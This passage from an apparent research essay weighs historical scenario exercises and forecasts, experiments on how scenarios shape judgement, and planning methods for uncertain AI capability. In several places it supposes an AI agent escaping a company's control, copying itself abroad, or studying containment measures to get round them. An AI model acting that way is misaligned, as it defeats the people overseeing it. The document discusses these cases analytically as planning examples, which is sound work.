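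Barrett credits briefings about Dark Winter with winning support for the campaign, but his source is the website SourceWatch. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) describes how little outsiders knew about the decision at the top of government. The chair of the government's vaccine advisers had suggested vaccinating no more than 20,000 people. Cheney reportedly wanted to vaccinate widely because he doubted that health officials could do it fast enough after an attack. But officials had reasons to worry apart from Dark Winter, including the anthrax letters of 2001 and reports that Iraq might have smallpox. The exercise had also implied that Iraq was behind its imaginary attack. Dark Winter may have made these fears more vivid, but nobody has shown that the campaign would have been smaller without it.

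Some of the exercise's lessons did not depend on the rate of ten. Montgomery and Nelson list several, including the shortage of spare hospital capacity, conflicts between state and federal governments, and the need to treat the public as people who can help. The Covid-19 pandemic exposed the first two problems in 2020, although it involved a different virus and no attack. The lesson about vaccine supply is less clear. Meltzer and colleagues recommended a stockpile of 40 million doses, more than three times what Dark Winter assumed. But responses to past outbreaks had used a median of 2,155 doses per case. At that rate, the 4,200 cases in their controlled outbreak would require about 9 million doses, so their recommendation includes a large margin.

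### Larger samples of forecasts

Studies that score many forecasts at once rely less on famous cases. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts of ground warfare technology from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten army scientists judged whether each technology existed by 2020, scoring the forecasts from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct). The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about vehicles, weapons and armour averaged 0.65.

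*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a similar difference. A panel rated a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. It judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications. Albright suggests that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

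These results look far better than those of Fye (2013). Kott and Perconti report that in that study only 14 per cent of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39 per cent of shorter ones. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Fye counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a technology predicted in 2000 for 2020 had to appear between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti would have given the same forecast the top score if the technology had appeared in 2001, even if only one country had a few experimental models. Fye also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

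Kott and Perconti's scoring was generous in other ways. They left out forecasts that were too vague to judge, and turned statements such as "this may be possible if research succeeds" into plain predictions. They also didn't count technologies that appeared unpredicted, so failing to mention drones, for example, would not have lowered an author's score. They acknowledge that this is a serious gap, but they repeated the 76 per cent figure in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), which recommends such forecasts to NATO.

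The most relevant finding for AI is that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about physical technology. This suggests that people may forecast what AI can do on a computer better than its effects on factories or weapons. AI forecasters have also predicted test scores better than revenue or public opinion. But they have often guessed too low, so high average accuracy for information technology doesn't show that anyone can predict when AI will reach a particular capability.

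### Useful conclusions from wrong numbers

Several of the famous cases have an important number that we can compare with what happened.

| Assumption | Assumed | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters a minute through a brain implant by 2020 | About 900 | About 90 | 10 times too high |
| Deaths from bombing in Britain | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war | At least 10 times too high |
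| Critical mass of uranium-235 | 0.6 kg | 46 kg | 77 times too low |
| People each smallpox patient infects | 10 | Median of 2 in past outbreaks | 5 times too high |

Frisch and Peierls made the largest error and still gave the best advice. So the accuracy of an assumed number is a poor guide to the quality of an exercise, and it matters more whether the conclusions depend on that number.

Frisch and Peierls reasoned about a process that physicists had already observed. They knew that uranium nuclei split, how much energy this releases and roughly how many neutrons come out. Drexler relied on an analogy with cells and on calculations about machines that nobody had made. But knowing the mechanism isn't enough to make a forecast accurate. The planners of the 1930s knew how a bomb kills, and the designers of Dark Winter had decades of records about smallpox.

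Both groups went wrong by assuming that a number was fixed when people could change it. Londoners who had never been bombed might stand in the street to watch an air raid, but they soon learned to take cover. Smallpox spreads less once doctors recognise it and isolate patients. A scenario needs to include whatever limits the threat, whether that is people's reactions or a shortage of something the threat depends on, like the raw materials in Drexler's example.

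Scenario writers could have tested in advance whether many of their conclusions would survive a change in assumptions. The designers of Dark Winter could have repeated their calculation with each patient infecting three people instead of ten. The emergency would have grown much more slowly, but the arguments between governors and the president would probably have been much the same. British planners could have used the wartime average of 16 casualties per ton, which would have cut their estimate to about a third. That would still have been too high, but it might have made them ask what the survivors would need.

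### How close the cases are to AI

Critics of AI scenarios most like to compare them to scenarios about nanotechnology. In both, a machine that can build more machines leads to explosive growth, and supporters point to something in nature, a cell or a brain, to show that such a machine is possible. The main difference is that nobody ever had a weak molecular assembler that improved each year, whereas AI models already do useful work and people can test them. The grey goo scenario, in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the biosphere, is therefore a fair warning against assuming that engineers will soon build something because physics allows it, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts about next year's AI models.

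The implants are a closer comparison to AI because people were extending a measured trend. The workshop's two data points were compatible with natural speech in 2013, in 2020 or much later, just as METR's time horizons fit several curves. The implants also improved in a way Nordmann had not considered. This history is a reason to distrust both precise dates and arguments that today's method can't reach the predicted capability.

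The estimates of bombing deaths are a useful comparison for AI cyberattacks. Planners based them on people who had little experience of air raids, and AISI's strongest results for AI hacking came from networks that nobody was defending. Defenders will adapt to AI attacks, as Londoners learned to take cover from bombs, though perhaps not as quickly. AI attackers can also adapt. Unlike a smallpox virus, an AI agent might study the measures meant to contain it and look for a way around them.

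People who compare AI with the atomic bomb often have Frisch and Peierls in mind, because the two saw with a short calculation what most experts had missed. They had an equation that linked a few measurable quantities to an explosion, but nobody has a similar equation for how much computing power or skill an AI would need to defeat a government. AI researchers can, however, experiment on real systems, while Frisch and Peierls had no sample of pure uranium-235. Their memorandum is therefore a good model for how to state an assumption and propose a test of it, but its success is weak evidence that anyone can work out the dangers of superintelligence on paper.

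Narayanan and Kapoor's imagined alien invasion is a poor analogy for AI, because nobody has any evidence that aliens are coming. A closer analogy would be an invasion that the aliens had announced without giving a date or describing themselves.

Such aliens would be a better analogy for AI than bombs or viruses in one respect, because they could have goals and respond to what people do. But an alien fleet would have its powers before anyone on Earth saw it, so people could only prepare to meet it. Engineers build AI, usually in weaker versions first, so governments can require tests of each version and stop a company from building the next one.

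## Whether exercises improve judgement or distort it

Comparing old scenarios with what happened shows which parts came true, but not how the scenarios affected the people who read or played them. Researchers have tested these effects in experiments, mostly with students and on topics other than AI. The results conflict, partly because the experiments measured different things.

An exercise can entertain players or change their minds without making them better at forecasting or deciding. Avin and colleagues report that players of their AI game seemed satisfied and that most were interested in playing again, but players could respond this way to a game they enjoyed without changing their minds. The facilitators' impression that Intelligence Rising changes players' beliefs and Vice President Cheney's request for a briefing after Dark Winter are both evidence of influence, but an exercise that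 misled people could have the same effect.

### Acting out a conflict

The strongest evidence for exercises comes from experiments on predicting what people in a dispute will decide. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise. Some students read a description and chose the likeliest outcome from a short list. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, received the same material by email. Other students acted out the dispute, each playing one role, and the group's decision counted as its forecast.

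In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator, who stepped in if the sides had not agreed after half an hour. Of 22 groups, 18 chose the settlement that the real parties had reached. Across the six disputes, role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent and students working alone 28 per cent, compared with 27 per cent expected from guessing.

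*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three disputes. Green left out one between a drug company and its customers because only the company's side had taken part in the role-play. It was also the only dispute in which game theorists had forecast more accurately than role-players, by 84 per cent to 76. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the other eight.

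| Dispute | Guessing | Students alone | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' demand for state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American footballers' share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steel company's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
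| Iraq and Syria's quarrel over river water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. Combining the results of several role-plays of the same dispute gave the right answer in seven of the eight cases, which is a good reason to run a game more than once.

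Acting out the dispute seems to be necessary. For *Role Thinking*, Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 younger students to think about how each side would see a dispute, without acting it out. The naval postgraduates were right 31 per cent of the time and the younger students 33 per cent, against 28 per cent for guessing. Groups who acted out the same nine disputes were right 60 per cent of the time. This fits Parson's view that games help because people react to each other's decisions.

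The players also didn't need to be experts. Green reports in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* that 106 forecasts by experts using their own judgement were little better than 169 by novices. So it may matter less than it seems that many Intelligence Rising players were students, at least for disputes that a student can understand from a few pages.

Green and Armstrong produced most of this evidence, and Armstrong already favoured role-play, so results from other researchers would be valuable. Participants also had a lot of help, because they knew who the parties were and roughly what each wanted, and they chose from a list of outcomes that included the right one. Nobody can write such a list for a crisis involving an AI that doesn't exist. Whoever plays an uncontrolled AI also has to invent its aims and powers, whereas a student playing a union negotiator can rely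 on the fact that unions have familiar aims and can strike.

Avin and colleagues cite research of this kind to support their own game. The research gives some reason to trust conclusions from such games about how governments and companies would treat each other, including those drawn from the RAND players' arguments about blaming China, but no reason to trust conclusions about the AI.

Even an accurate exercise may not improve a decision. Green's 2002 paper describes how a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of rival generators before the government reorganised the market. The executives ignored the result because they expected real companies to behave very differently from the players. A manager later told Green that the game had predicted what happened, as the company found out "to our cost".

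### Scenarios and overconfidence

When people give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer, the range is usually too narrow. Supporters of scenario planning hope that imagining several futures will correct this. In 1993 the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker found that business students forecasting quantities such as profit margins and market shares widened their ranges after working with scenarios. His study had no control group, so some students might have widened their ranges simply because they were asked twice.

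Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group and got nearly the opposite result. They asked 186 psychology students to forecast things such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Before forecasting, the students read one scenario, two or none. Reading any scenario made them more confident, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. But the number and type of scenarios did affect a separate measure of how uncertain they were. Someone can give a wide range and still feel sure of the forecast in the middle of it, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

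Showing people opposite futures can push their forecasts further apart. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people who forecast from an optimistic or pessimistic scenario made more extreme forecasts, and were more confident in them, if they had also seen the opposite scenario. In another experiment, people used a product's past sales figures to decide how much of it to make. They made worse decisions if they also received best-case and worst-case scenarios, because they focused on whichever scenario fitted the latest sales figure and discounted the other.

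Officials may not take every scenario equally seriously, which is a problem for the common advice to give them several AI scenarios instead of one. An official who has just read about a new model breaking into a company network may take an alarming scenario seriously and treat a calm one as a formality.

Scenario authors often say that their stories are plausible, not probable. An experiment in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) suggests that many readers ignore the distinction. People asked for extreme but "plausible" outcomes gave much the same values as people asked for "probable" ones. Only the word "surprising" produced more extreme values, so authors who want readers to look beyond their usual expectations should probably ask for surprising outcomes.

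### Scenarios and decisions

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested whether scenario planning reduces the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, more people may accept an operation when told that 90 of 100 patients survive it than when told that 10 of 100 die. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced the effect. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves.

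The most realistic tests were day-long workshops that Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran with transport experts at three US public agencies, reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). The agencies were deciding what to build for the next thirty years. Each expert first said which investments the agency should make and was then randomly assigned to one of three or four scenarios. The experts judged the investments again after discussing their own scenario, and once more after hearing about all of them.

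In a workshop at an ocean port, 71 per cent of the experts' judgements changed after they had worked with a single scenario. The changes tended to follow the scenario. Among changed judgements about investments that the scenario group had voted useful, 63 per cent became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. Among those about investments voted wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Average confidence hardly changed, from 81.1 per cent before the workshop to 81.4 per cent after the experts had seen all the scenarios.

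This is close to what critics of AI exercises fear, since the scenario an expert happened to be given affected their advice about real investments. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same experts voted on which investments counted as useful and then judged those investments more favourably. Part of the pattern may only show that people were consistent. There was also no control group, so we can't tell how many judgements would have changed anyway.

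Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37 per cent of their judgements at the port. An exercise may therefore have the least effect on the most overconfident people.

Phadnis and colleagues studied a scenario workshop at a federal agency. Before the workshop, 65 per cent of the experts' recommendations were for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects. After the experts had considered several scenarios, this fell to 50 per cent, a change many planners would welcome. However, the questionnaire told them which options were more flexible, so some may have guessed what the organisers hoped to see.

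*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) found a similar shift among people choosing how to manage a fishery. Some used a computer tool that presented the future as scenarios, and others used one that presented it as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of possible conditions. This seems to be mainly because they focused more on the worst cases. That focus helps if the tool covers the right range. The designers of the fishery exercise could set that range themselves, but nobody knows the worst case for advanced AI.

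A better test of decisions is a task with a right answer. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business simulation that players could win only by abandoning a strategy that had stopped working. Imagining several futures helped them switch. But the researchers designed the game to reward switching, and a method that makes people more willing to change course could hurt a company whose old strategy still works.

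*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) found that staff at four companies tended to rely more on intuition after scenario planning. Intuition helps people who have had many chances to learn from their mistakes, like firefighters. Nobody has had that practice with superintelligence, so relying more on intuition might make officials worse at preparing for it.

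### Why detailed stories seem likely

A scenario becomes less probable with every event its author adds, but it often becomes more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in the early 1980s with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though both events together can't be more likely than the break in relations alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

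Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI agent escapes from a company's control, a 30 per cent chance that an escaped agent copies itself abroad, and a 50 per cent chance that governments then fail to stop it within a month. The chance of the whole story is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5 per cent. A reader may still find it more believable than the statement alone that an agent escapes, because each event explains the next. If a story has ten events, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is only 11 per cent.

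One of Avin and colleagues' games ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a universal basic income and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. The precise unemployment figure makes the result sound as if someone had calculated it. Schoemaker suspected that scenario planning works partly by exploiting people's tendency to believe detailed stories. A convincing story about an unwelcome future can correct their excessive confidence in the future they expected, but it can also make them take a very unlikely future seriously.

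Philip Tetlock found a related problem when he had political experts work through scenarios about the futures of countries such as Canada. After imagining how each outcome could come about, the experts gave probabilities that added up to more than 1, although the outcomes excluded each other and their probabilities should have totalled exactly 1. The effect was stronger among flexible thinkers, probably because they found it easier to imagine how each outcome might happen. These thinkers were usually the better forecasters in his research.

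An official might start by giving a 40 per cent chance that AI progress stalls, 40 per cent that it continues steadily, 15 per cent that AGI arrives under human control and 5 per cent that it arrives and escapes control. After reading a vivid story about each, the official might say 45, 45, 30 and 20 per cent, which adds up to 140. Dividing each figure by 1.4 brings the total back to 100, but the chance that AGI escapes control is then about 14 per cent, nearly three times the original figure, even though the official has learned no new facts about AI. If an exercise covers only one scenario, the official has no total to check.

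Training can reduce such errors. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training in a contest about real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. One group took a 45-minute course in scenarios, which covered imagining more possibilities, drawing decision trees, and avoiding incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 1. Over the first year this group forecast better than people with no training, and people who took a 45-minute course in probability, including the use of reference classes, did better still.

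Mellers and colleagues found modest differences in accuracy, using a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. In the first week of a question, people working alone scored 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Midway through the time a question was open, they scored 0.40 with or without scenario training, while untrained people who discussed questions in teams scored 0.33. So if players forecast better after an AI exercise, it may be just because they talked to each other.

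The evidence on how threatening stories affect policy is weaker, because most of it isn't experimental. Kanwisher's figure of 90 per cent for surprise attacks in RAND's 1960 scenarios describes what planners wrote, not how their beliefs changed. They may have concentrated on surprise attacks because these would have been the most damaging, even though they knew other routes to war were more likely. The figure is still a useful warning against building a whole collection of exercises around one kind of threat. If nearly every AI game begins with an escaped superintelligence, players will get little practice with other situations.

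Montgomery and Nelson cite a 2018 survey experiment by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No*, which found that people who watch more films about armed AI are more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is a correlation, and something else about these viewers could explain it. Opposing autonomous weapons also isn't a mistake, so the finding doesn't show that the films distorted anyone's judgement.

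Montgomery and Nelson also describe how two presidents reacted to fiction. Bill Clinton increased spending on biological defence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. After watching *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, Ronald Reagan asked how secure the nuclear command system was. His staff could investigate this whether or not the film was realistic, and they reported that the problem was worse than he had thought.

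### A trial of AI exercises

The published accounts of Robot Insurgency and Intelligence Rising describe no comparison group, so they can't show whether players would have reached the same conclusions in an ordinary discussion, or how much the particular AI they faced influenced them. A randomised trial could test both.

The organisers would put officials and AI specialists into groups and randomly assign each group to one of four activities. Some groups would play an exercise in which the AI can break only into badly defended networks, and others would play the same exercise with an AI that can break into any network. A third set would discuss the same policy questions for the same length of time without a scenario, and a fourth would read the scenario without playing it.

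Before and after, each person would privately answer four kinds of question:

- How likely is it that an AI with the strong version's powers will exist by a given date?
- If it does exist, how likely are particular consequences, such as a government failing to shut it down?
- How likely are certain events in the coming year, such as a new test result or a new law?
- How should a ministry divide £100 million among measures such as a register of data centres, equipment for cutting off networks, and backups?

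The organisers would tell everyone that they had chosen the AI's powers by drawing lots, and would leave out any argument that one version is more realistic. The draw then gives no evidence about real AI, so it shouldn't affect the answers to the first question. If players who faced the strong AI put the chance of such a system at 30 per cent on average, and those who faced the weak one put it at 20, the exercise has distorted their judgement by about ten points.

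A change in the answers to the second question could be real learning. Players might have discovered, for example, that no official has the power to order a shutdown. The budgets would show how much the advice depends on the AI's assumed capability. If players who faced the weak AI spend the money very differently from those who faced the strong one, a report to the ministry based on a single version would mostly reflect which AI the designers chose. If both sets of players buy backups and the discussion groups don't, the players have learned something from the exercise that doesn't depend on that choice.

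After a year, the organisers could score the short-run forecasts, but they couldn't score forecasts about superintelligence until it arrived or the deadline passed. Decisions are harder to score. After six months, the organisers could run a surprise exercise about a different AI, judged by people who don't know what each group did the first time. They could also check whether players had fixed any faults they found, such as an emergency telephone list stored on a vulnerable network.

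The trial would need many groups, because players in the same room influence each other. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2022) discusses what researchers should count as one case in such experiments. In a game, it is closer to the group than the player. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of players by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members' answers are, from 0 to 1. With 12 players in each group and ρ at 0.2, the divisor is 3.2. RAND's 50 players would then provide about as much information as 16 people questioned separately.

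A trial needs about 63 independent people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two versions. Multiplying by 3.2 gives about 200 players, or 17 groups, per version. All four versions would need 68 groups and about 800 people, whereas Intelligence Rising's facilitators reported on 43 games in four years. The trial would need somewhat fewer people if the organisers used the answers from before the exercise to compare each person with their own starting point.

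A trial of written scenarios would be much cheaper, because people who read alone don't influence each other. The organisers could give some people AI 2027 as published, some a version in which the AI improves five times more slowly, and some an essay of the same length with the same facts but no story. About 63 readers per text would be enough to detect an effect of the same size.

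## Planning for a range of possible capabilities

Even after its exercises, the interior ministry has to decide what to fund before it knows how capable the AI it faces will be. Some planning methods treat that capability as a variable. Planners test each policy against many levels of capability and look for a robust policy, meaning one that does acceptably well across many possible futures.

### Choosing by regret

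Suppose the ministry can wait, prepare by buying backups and drafting emergency powers, or halt development of powerful AI in its country. The table gives the total loss from each option, including any damage the AI does, in invented units.

| | Low capability | Middle capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Prepare | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| Halt | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each option has the lowest cost in one column. An option's regret is its cost minus the lowest cost in the same column, which shows how much worse it turns out than the best choice for that future. At high capability, the best choice is to halt, which costs 30. Waiting costs 100, so a ministry that waited has a regret of 70.

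| | Low capability | Middle capability | High capability | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 25 | 70 | 70 |
| Prepare | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Halt | 30 | 15 | 0 | 30 |

A ministry that wants its worst regret to be as small as possible will prepare, and it can reach this decision without any probabilities.

A rough probability can be enough to make a decision. Suppose only low and high capability are possible, and the probability of high capability is p. The expected loss is 100p for waiting, 10 + 40p for preparing and 30 for halting. Preparing has a lower expected loss than waiting if p is above 1/6, and a lower one than halting if p is below 1/2. An official who puts the probability at 20 per cent and one who puts it at 45 per cent can therefore agree to prepare. Disagreements about the probability matter here only if the estimates fall on different sides of 1/6 or 1/2.

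However, the table's figures depend on preparations working fairly well even against a highly capable AI. If such an AI could get round them, the ministry would pay for the preparations and suffer the disaster as well, at a total cost of 110. The worst regret from preparing would then be 80, and halting would win with 30. Preparing wins only while its cost at high capability stays below 60. That cost is 50 in the table, so if it were a fifth higher, preparing would no longer win. The ministry has avoided assuming which AI will arrive, but it still has to assume how well each policy would work against it, and the critics can object to that too.

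They can also object to the choice of columns. Suppose someone adds a column for an AI so powerful that waiting or preparing would lead to a loss of 1,000, while halting would still lead to a loss of 30. The regret rule then favours halting, however unlikely that AI is, which is the same mistake as the "one percent doctrine". But if halting would also fail and lead to a loss of 1,000, the new column doesn't affect the choice, because every regret in it is zero.

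Adding an option can change the rule's choice even when the rule rejects the new option. For example, suppose an international ban would cost 40 at low or middle capability and 5 at high. Its worst regret is 40, so the rule doesn't choose it. But the ban lowers the best cost at high capability from 30 to 5, which raises the worst regret from preparing to 45. The rule then switches from preparing to halting. It is hard to see why a rejected ban should make halting better than preparing. Calculating regrets is a good way to find out which numbers matter, but a ministry shouldn't follow the rule automatically.

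### Robust decision making

A real decision may depend on dozens of unknown numbers, which is too many to work through by hand. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe a method that uses computers for this, called robust decision making. Planners begin by listing:

- uncertainties they can't control, such as how capable AI becomes;
- actions they could take, such as building a register of data centres;
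- models of how actions and uncertainties together produce results;
- measures of success, which may differ between the people involved.

A computer then tests each policy against hundreds to millions of combinations of assumptions. Analysts search the results for conditions in which a policy fails, and the planners revise the policy and test it again. In ordinary planning, planners instead start with a best estimate of the future and choose a policy to suit it.

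*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested a Southern Californian water agency's plan for the years to 2030. The analysts ran the plan through 200 sets of plausible assumptions and counted it as failing if it cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120 of them, but this doesn't mean it had a 60 per cent chance of failing, because the analysts didn't choose the sets to be equally likely.

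The analysts varied six quantities and found that the plan did badly only when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, the share of rain soaking into the ground dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. The agency could cut the number of failures to about 30 without changing its first investments if it compared supply with demand every five years and acted when the gap grew too large. It chose to add more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which brought the number down to 25.

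The method can also expose a bad assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had calculated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Over thousands of runs, RAND varied 17 quantities, including how much Congress would pay these owners. The guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level of payment above zero, and Congress did renew it. RAND chose both examples to promote its method, so they show that it can help but not how often it does.

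The 2003 book applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the entire twenty-first century. Every fixed policy the team tried did badly in some futures. The team settled on a policy that set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted the effort each year, within cost limits. Colleagues then invented surprises to test it. It still did badly in a few futures, and the team described adopting it as a bet that those futures would not happen. This is also a good way to present advice about AI, because the minister can see which assumptions the policy still depends on.

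Water engineers know roughly how rain becomes groundwater, but nobody has a tested model of how an AI's capability turns into damage. Even if the ministry ran its register through a million futures, every run would include a guess about whether the AI needs a data centre. Lempert and colleagues recommend varying the models as well as the numbers, but planners can vary only what they have thought of. The ministry could still use the runs to find out which guesses matter most, then pay someone to test them.

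### Assumption-based planning

A ministry can look for weak points in an existing plan without a computer. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to thirty years ahead. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that matter most and could fail within the period the plan covers. They then choose signposts, which are observable events that would show an assumption is failing. They also choose "shaping actions" to influence whether it fails and "hedging actions" to prepare in case it does.

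In his later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar gives the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, booking a table is a shaping action, and asking in advance to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action.

The ministry's register depends on the assumption that a dangerous AI would need a specialised data centre. A test in which such an AI ran on ordinary office computers would be a signpost that the assumption was failing. The ministry could try to keep the assumption true by persuading companies not to release small but dangerous models. It could hedge by installing equipment to cut off networks.

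Dewar and colleagues decide whether to hedge now or wait by comparing how much warning a signpost would give with how long the action takes. If the equipment takes 18 months to install and the signpost would come six months before an attack, a ministry that waited for the signpost would finish installing the equipment a year after the attack. An emergency order that officials could draft and sign in a day can wait. If there may be no warning, the ministry can postpone only what it could do quickly after the assumption failed.

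A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake, which is a demanding standard. At an Army workshop, planners imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman, but they couldn't name a single event that would show this was happening. They found it easier to name signposts for new weapons, because armies demonstrate and deploy weapons openly.

The method can also miss combined failures, because planners normally consider one failed assumption at a time. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), and Dewar and colleagues think that examining them all would paralyse planning. They make exceptions for combinations that clearly matter. But the Californian water plan failed only when three things went wrong together, and nobody knew which three until the computer had run the cases.

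The main evidence for assumption-based planning is that planners like it. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing in the short term can prove a planning method works. Dewar recalls that in late 2000 he told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The planner agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished.

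### Applying the methods to AI

AI researchers have adapted scenario planning by listing what Convergence Analysis calls "strategic parameters", the features of the world that most affect which policies would work. Two of these are when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make AI safe. Combining three arrival dates with three levels of difficulty gives nine scenarios, and planners can consider how well a policy would work in each.

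Considering the parameters together can lead to a different conclusion than considering each one alone. For example, someone might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but prefer it sooner if making it safe turns out to be easy. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of whether the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops. The study's parameters had 486 possible combinations, so the researchers mostly examined the parameters one at a time and could have missed such interactions. Clarke and colleagues instead drew a diagram of how 26 parameters affect each other and the risk of catastrophe, but its results depend on whether those connections are correct.

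Convergence Analysis suggests using scenarios to decide which questions to forecast. In the regret example, the ministry most needs to know whether its preparations would hold up against a highly capable AI, which it couldn't learn from a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

The Ottawa workshop did part of what robust planning requires. Its main finding, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, was that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. But the workshop matched each response to the scenario it suited. A robust planner would also test each response against the other scenarios, asking, for example, how badly encouraging AI adoption would turn out if someone then built an uncontrollable superintelligence.

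RAND researchers have argued for contingency plans, which governments write in advance and use only if a particular crisis happens. Smith and colleagues think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the American government to manage mainly through rules made beforehand. They expect policy to develop through crises and want officials to have plans ready for several. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) likewise advises national security leaders to be ready to change strategy this decade, whether or not they expect much from AI. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) argues for making resilience and risk management central to national AI strategy.

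Contingency plans are worth writing under deep uncertainty because they cost little and commit the government to almost nothing. But a plan that calls for backup communications is useless if nobody has bought the equipment. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says that both plans and tools must exist long before a crisis. The tools cost much more, so the ministry again has to ask which AI they would work against. RAND's "no-regret" responses left that question open.

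### Commitments triggered by a measurement

AI companies have tried to avoid forecasting by promising to act once tests show that a model has a certain capability. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic said it would apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next threshold.

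Parts of this worked. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require AI developers to publish such frameworks.

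But the thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it found that ambiguous results were a weak argument for asking governments and other companies to act.

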